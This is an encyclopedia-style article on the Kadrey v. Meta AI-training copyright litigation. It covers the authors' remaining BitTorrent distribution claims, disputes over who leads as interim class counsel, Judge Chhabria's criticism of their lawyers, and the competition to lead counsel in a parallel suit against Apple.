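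In its opposition, Meta (2026) noted that Alsup wrote in the next sentence of his order that he did not need to decide the case on that rule. Meta argued that the two results differed because Anthropic had kept its pirated books in a permanent general library, whereas Meta had used its copies only to develop AI. Meta also objected that the authors had waited nearly a year, that the remaining claims would continue during an appeal, and that the authors were seeking review of the easy question first while saving the hard one.

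Chhabria refused the request on 8 July, though he called the question "a difficult one" and wrote that Alsup's opinion "makes a good point", in the order quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors' motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026). He expected a final judgment soon in at least one of the suits against Meta, and the appeals court could then consider downloading together with the other questions about AI training.

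That first judgment may well come in someone else's case. The Ninth Circuit could then settle the law on downloading before the thirteen authors can appeal. A decision in favour of another plaintiff could still help them, because Chhabria can revise his 2025 ruling until he enters final judgment in their case.

### The remaining claims

The authors' surviving claims concern torrenting. They added the first of these in January 2025, after the period for gathering evidence had ended. Chhabria found that they had not waited too long, because an earlier reference in the case had indicated that Meta was not torrenting, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026). At the same time, the authors added claims under a California computer-fraud law and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Chhabria dismissed the California claim, and Meta won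 summary judgment on the other within a week of the fair use ruling, according to Barry Sookman's *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (2025).

BitTorrent software can upload pieces of a file while the user is still downloading it, which the parties call "leeching", and after the download is complete, which they call "seeding". A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding, but apparently not leeching. The authors infer that Meta must have uploaded at least some of what it downloaded. Meta answers that this would not prove it uploaded any of their books, which were a tiny part of the libraries involved.

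Evidence the authors produced in 2026 shows that Jelmer Van Der Linde, then a Meta employee, refused an assignment in early 2024 to torrent Anna's Archive, a collection of pirate libraries. Van Der Linde complained to a manager that the work would mean uploading during the download, and that re-uploading copyrighted material was "not very legal". This supports the claim that Meta knew about the risk, but it does not show which files left Meta's computers.

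Since Chhabria allowed another amendment in March 2026, the authors have had two kinds of claim:

- **Direct infringement:** Meta itself made their books available to other BitTorrent users, copied them in the process and distributed them.
- **Contributory infringement:** Meta helped those users to infringe, and supported LibGen and Anna's Archive, partly by bearing some of their data-transfer costs.

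Meta denies both and argues that fair use protects the torrenting too. Chhabria's 2025 ruling covered reproduction, which is a separate right from distribution under copyright law, so it does not settle that argument.

The parties are still collecting evidence. On 19 October 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent LibGen and Anna's Archive. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of pirate-library data that it later deleted, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). Entrepreneur Media requested the order, which also covers the Kadrey case.

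Under the schedule set in June, the authors' first summary judgment brief is due on 11 December 2026, and Chhabria will hear the motions on 25 February 2027. The authors still want to represent a class and seek statutory damages, which do not require proof of lost sales. They cannot yet gather evidence for class certification. According to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Fourth Amended Complaint April 2026* (2026), Chhabria ruled that the named plaintiffs must first survive summary judgment on both the distribution and contributory claims.

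## Who led the case for the authors

*Kadrey v. Meta* has interim lead counsel but no permanent class counsel, because no judge has certified a class. Judge Chhabria appointed Boies Schiller Flexner as interim lead on 18 October 2024, less than four weeks after the firm joined the case. In the order, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he named a second firm, Lieff Cabraser Heimann & Bernstein, only as "additional counsel". He had raised the idea of co-lead counsel two weeks earlier but did not appoint any. Neither firm had filed either of the 2023 suits.

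### What interim class counsel do

A judge who certifies a class must also appoint lawyers to represent it. Rule 23(g)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge choose interim counsel before deciding on certification. It sets no test, so judges usually borrow the four factors that they must weigh for the permanent post. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín listed them in her *Order Denying Motion to Appoint Interim Lead Counsel* (2024) in the parallel case against OpenAI:

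- the work the lawyers have done to identify or investigate the claims
- their experience with class actions, other complex cases and the type of claim involved
- their knowledge of the relevant law
- the resources they will commit to the class

The judge may also consider anything else that affects the lawyers' ability to represent the class fairly and adequately.

These factors help a judge decide whether a firm could do the job, but not whether an appointment is needed yet. On that question, Martínez-Olguín relied on a 2020 ruling by Chhabria in the litigation over the weedkiller Roundup. He wrote that judges normally wait for certification unless there is a special reason to act sooner, and that the standard is whether an appointment is "necessary to protect the interests of the putative class", meaning the proposed class.

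Competition between firms can be a reason to appoint interim counsel. If several firms have clients in the same proposed class, each may want to question the same witnesses, argue the same motions and negotiate its own settlement. An appointment determines who makes those decisions. It also gives the chosen firm an advantage in seeking the permanent post.

Only a judge can authorise a firm to act for the rest of the proposed class. Without an appointment, firms can still sign a complaint together, divide the work and announce a partnership, and a lawyer can type "lead counsel" under a signature.

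### The Saveri firm's requests in 2024

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm, Matthew Butterick and Bryan Clobes of Cafferty Clobes Meriwether & Sprengel signed the thirteen authors' joint complaint in December 2023, so lawyers from both original suits were already working together when the authors asked Chhabria to make the Saveri firm sole interim lead counsel. Eslinger (2024) reported in the Law360 article *'What's The Point?'* that, at a hearing on 25 January 2024, Chhabria asked "What's the point?" when no class had been certified.

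Chhabria denied the request without prejudice, so the authors could try again. The docket entry, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 20 copyright lawsuits v. AI (Mar. 22, 2024)* (2024), refers only to the reasons he gave at the hearing. His question there suggests that he objected to the timing, as one would expect from his Roundup ruling, rather than to the firm.

The same thirteen authors and Paul Tremblay made the same request in the OpenAI case, and nobody opposed it. Martínez-Olguín cancelled the hearing planned for 2 May and denied the motion on 26 April. She wrote that the authors had addressed the four factors but had not explained why she should appoint anyone before certification. Above all, they had described no rivalry between the firms and no uncertainty about their roles. The Saveri firm had told her that Butterick and Clobes supported it, and it did not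 argue that the lawyers needed an appointment to coordinate their work. She cited, among others, a case against the hard-drive maker Seagate in which a judge had found an appointment unnecessary because the lawyers had apparently meant to cooperate from the start. The other lawyers' support may have shown that the Saveri firm was suitable, but it also weakened the case for appointing anyone. She allowed the authors to ask again if circumstances changed.

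The Saveri firm's rivals were in New York, where other firms had brought authors' suits against OpenAI. The Saveri firm was trying to intervene in those suits and have them paused or transferred. ChatGPT Is Eating the World described this as an attempt to "wrest control" of the book authors' class actions. Martínez-Olguín had already refused to stop the defendants from litigating in New York. An appointment in California might have strengthened the firm's position in that dispute, but it would not have given the firm authority over the New York suits.

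After the California cases moved to New York, Judge Sidney Stein appointed lead and co-lead counsel in May 2025. None of the six lawyers named in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Picks Firms Arguing Against OpenAI in Consolidated Suit* (2025) came from the Saveri firm. Stein also gave the class action plaintiffs a few more days to propose another appointment.

Other judges in San Francisco have been more willing to appoint interim lead counsel early. In January 2025 Judge Charles Breyer appointed Saveri in authors' suits against the AI companies Databricks and Mosaic ML, also on an unopposed motion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Joseph Saveri appointed interim lead counsel in O'Nan, Makkai suits* (2025). The rule leaves the decision to the judge's discretion, so the refusals in the Meta and OpenAI cases were not findings that the firm was unfit.

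### The September 2024 hearing

Chhabria came to doubt the firm's fitness eight months later. The period for gathering evidence was due to end on 30 September 2024. On 12 September the authors' lawyers, who had not yet taken any depositions, asked to take 35 from Meta's side, or alternatively 180 hours of testimony. In his *Discovery Order*, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson (2024) criticised their timing and refused the request because nobody could fit that many depositions into the second half of September. He said he would reconsider if the deadline moved.

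The authors had also asked Chhabria for 97 more days. Their lawyers said that they needed internal documents to find out whether Meta knew it was training on pirated books, and that their experts had tens of thousands of technical documents to analyse. At a hearing on 20 September, he gave them 14 days to finish a few remaining depositions. He blamed the delay largely on the lawyers' failure to raise disputes over evidence in time. "You are not doing your job," he told Joseph Saveri, as quoted in *Judge Chhabria chastises Joseph Saveri law firm* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024).

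His other warning had more serious legal consequences. Bloomberg Law's *Sarah Silverman Lawyers Get Judge's Harsh Rebuke in Meta AI Case* (2024) quotes him as saying, "I will not certify a class represented by this legal team." A judge can certify a class only after finding that it will be adequately represented, so the proposed class action could have failed regardless of what Meta had done with the books.

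Chhabria said this left him in a "bind", because the lawyers had caused the problem, but the case raised an important issue for society and the court had a duty to the proposed class. He advised the lawyers to bring in firms with "the resources and the wherewithal" to litigate it properly. According to the court's minutes, quoted in Meta's *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Amend Case Management Schedule* (2024), before considering another extension he wanted "a newly constituted team" and a clear account of the missing evidence he needed to decide fair use.

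Saveri's firm asked to be interim lead counsel in the Meta case, and Chhabria turned it down in January. ChatGPT Is Eating the World later wrote, incorrectly, that Saveri "didn't even get a chance" at the post because of what Chhabria said that September.

### How Boies Schiller became lead counsel

On 24 September, four days after the hearing, the Joseph Saveri Law Firm (2024) announced that it, Butterick and their co-counsel were "partnering with" Boies Schiller, the firm of the veteran litigator David Boies. The announcement still named Chabon as a plaintiff, although he had left by early July, and it did not call any of the firms lead counsel. According to a footnote in Meta's brief, one of the new lawyers told The Recorder, a legal newspaper, the same day that the firm's specific role had not yet been discussed.

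The new team proposed a longer schedule a day after entering the case. Meta complained that the lawyers had not yet seen the transcript of the 20 September hearing and had asked Meta for a copy. It also argued that most of the evidence they wanted was irrelevant or that they already had it. Meta wrote that LibGen, the pirate library, was "not at issue in this case", though it had given the authors the LibGen data and documents about it. The new lawyers' request proved well founded on this point, since Meta's torrenting of LibGen is now central to the authors' remaining claims.

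Boies spoke for the authors at a video hearing before Chhabria on 4 October, and the Saveri firm deferred to him, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 32 copyright lawsuits v. AI (Oct. 7, 2024)* (2024). Chhabria "reluctantly" extended the period for gathering evidence to 13 December and moved the fair use hearing from March to May 2025.

Lieff Cabraser also attended on behalf of Christopher Farnsworth, who had just filed his own proposed class action. Rachel Geman of that firm told Chhabria that Farnsworth's lawyers were there to make sure book authors' interests were protected. Two legal teams now had clients in overlapping proposed classes, and no one had settled the teams' roles. Martínez-Olguín had found no such uncertainty about the lawyers' roles in the OpenAI case.

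Chhabria told the two groups to discuss either consolidating the suits, with the Boies and Cabraser firms as "co-lead counsel", or pausing Farnsworth's suit. This order may be why *Kadrey v. Meta* is described as having interim co-lead counsel, but in it Chhabria only told the lawyers to discuss the options.

*David Boies firm asks to be interim lead counsel* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) describes a joint letter in which the two firms asked Chhabria to consolidate the suits, make Boies Schiller interim lead counsel and let Lieff Cabraser assist. Because the firms agreed, Chhabria did not have to choose between them. His order of 18 October adopted their plan in a few sentences and did not discuss the four factors.

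### Titles in the later filings

The lawyers' signatures don't reliably show who held the appointment. Three weeks after the order, Boies Schiller signed a *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Omnibus Discovery Letter Brief* (2024) only as "Counsel for Plaintiffs", and Lieff Cabraser did not appear on it. By December, Boies Schiller was using the interim lead title.

The three-page *Plaintiffs' Statement of Supplemental Authority* (2025), filed that May, ends by giving the title "Interim Lead Counsel" to Boies Schiller alone. Chhabria's order supports that title. It gives Lieff Cabraser a supporting role and does not mention Cafferty Clobes. The statement's first page could suggest that the three firms shared the lead, because it lists them together at the top as counsel for the plaintiffs and the proposed class.

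The same three firms are listed first on the authors' June 2026 motion about limited searches and depositions (*Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion for Leave re*, 2026). Cafferty Clobes, which came into the case as one of Chabon's original firms, is now listed above the Saveri firm, which filed the first suit. Daniel Muller, who filed the Chabon complaint, was still listed among the authors' lawyers in November 2024 but not in the May 2025 filing. Saveri and Butterick were listed both times.

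### Chhabria's criticism of the new team

Chhabria kept criticising the authors' lawyers after the change of lead. In February 2025 he objected to their "over the top" rhetoric in court and in their filings, according to Miller's *Authors suing Meta for AI copyright infringement face critical US judge* (2025). That June the authors lost the fair use ruling for lack of evidence of market harm. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Wary of Authors' Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025) reported that when they asked for more of Meta's records in November, he told them their own side was the "primary reason" the record might be incomplete.

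Chhabria's longest criticism came on 25 March 2026, in the *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026). The authors wanted to add the contributory infringement claim, and he wanted to know why they had not done so in November 2024, when they asked to add the distribution claim based on the same uploading.

The lawyers said that their understanding of Meta's file sharing had "crystallized" as the evidence came in. They argued that earlier documents had shown that Meta distributed pirated files in 2024, but that the most important evidence, which Meta had produced only weeks before, gave them details they had lacked.

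Chhabria called this "a bunch of doubletalk". He reasoned that if the lawyers had known too little in November 2024 to allege contributory infringement, they had also known too little to allege distribution. He thought they had noticed the missing claim only when they saw it in Entrepreneur Media's suit. In his view, they had then realised that the way torrenting works might give Meta a defence to the distribution claim but not to the contributory infringement claim. He wrote that they should have admitted the oversight and asked to correct it.

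His answer is persuasive because the two claims rest on the same alleged uploads. New detail could help the authors prove contributory infringement at trial, but they did not need it to make the allegation.

Chhabria also found that the lawyers had made false statements about Meta. They had told him that Meta "never once suggested" a fair use defence to the distribution claim until late on the evening of 27 February 2026. According to Chhabria, Meta had told them and the court months earlier that it was considering one. He said the lawyers had repeatedly attacked Meta to distract from their own mistakes, particularly since Boies Schiller took the lead. He wrote that they seemed "so intent on bashing Meta that they are unable to exercise proper judgment".

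### Why he allowed the new claim anyway

Chhabria "reluctantly" granted the request, mainly to protect authors who had no part in choosing these lawyers. He considered what would happen if he refused the new claim and certified a class on distribution alone, and a jury then found for Meta. A plaintiff who loses a lawsuit generally cannot sue again over the same facts under a different legal theory. That rule might also bar class members who had not opted out, and many of them would not realise that staying in meant giving up a potentially stronger claim.

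Meta had little to lose because it already had to defend against contributory infringement in Entrepreneur Media's suit. The two cases also shared evidence, and Chhabria had just granted Meta's request to align their expert schedules. He wrote that the authors' lawyers had "lucked into" this situation. He also let them change the class definition and add the three authors' companies as plaintiffs.

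Chhabria refused to let the authors start gathering evidence about the class, remarking that their lawyers already had enough to focus on. A proposed class action normally pauses the time limit for potential class members to bring their own suits. In a footnote, Chhabria asked whether the pause continues on a claim that the named plaintiffs have lost before certification, as these authors had on training. He suspected that their lawyers had missed this problem. He did not answer the question, which could matter to any author still waiting to sue.

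Bloomberg Law's *Meta IP Judge Bashes Boies Schiller, But Lets Authors Amend Suit* (2026) noted how much of the order dealt with the lawyers' conduct. Still, Chhabria did not remove Boies Schiller as interim lead counsel or repeat his 2024 warning to Saveri that he would not certify a class with the team then in charge. If the case reaches class certification, he will have to choose class counsel, and the interim post does not guarantee Boies Schiller the permanent one.

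### The contest to lead the Apple case

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the same federal court, took a more formal approach in a copyright case against Apple. She consolidated three suits on 14 November 2025 and gave lawyers a week to apply to be interim lead counsel. ChatGPT Is Eating the World questioned whether so new a case needed one, in *Plaintiffs' lawyers from 3 firms vying to be interim lead class counsel* (2025). But there was open competition, with one application from the lawyers in each suit:

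| Plaintiff | Firms applying | Part of their pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrix | Keller Rohrback and Susman Godfrey | Susman Godfrey had represented the plaintiffs in the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement |
| Alexander | Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy and Bleichmar Fonti & Auld | The strongest complaint, and a "rising star" paired with an experienced lawyer |
| Martinez-Conde | Joseph Saveri Law Firm | Open to joint leadership, with one firm from each suit |

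Susman Godfrey wrote that none of its competitors had got a class certified, beaten a fair use defence at summary judgment or reached a settlement in a generative AI case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple AI Copyright Case Has Firms Vying to Lead Class Counsel*.

Gonzalez Rogers questioned the applicants at a hearing on 27 January 2026. She asked Apple's lawyers whether they had concerns about any of the applicants, and they raised none. Three days later, in her *Order Appointing Interim Co-Lead Counsel* (2026), she chose William Dreher of Keller Rohrback and Rohit Nath of Susman Godfrey. She had considered the factors in the rule, whether the lawyers had enough time for the case, and who was funding the litigation.

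Chhabria had appointed a firm without setting an end date, whereas Gonzalez Rogers appointed two people for one year. Neither may send a colleague to court in their place without her approval. To keep the post, they must apply to her privately, report the time and money they have spent, and disclose any outside funding. Their first applications are due by December 25, 2026.
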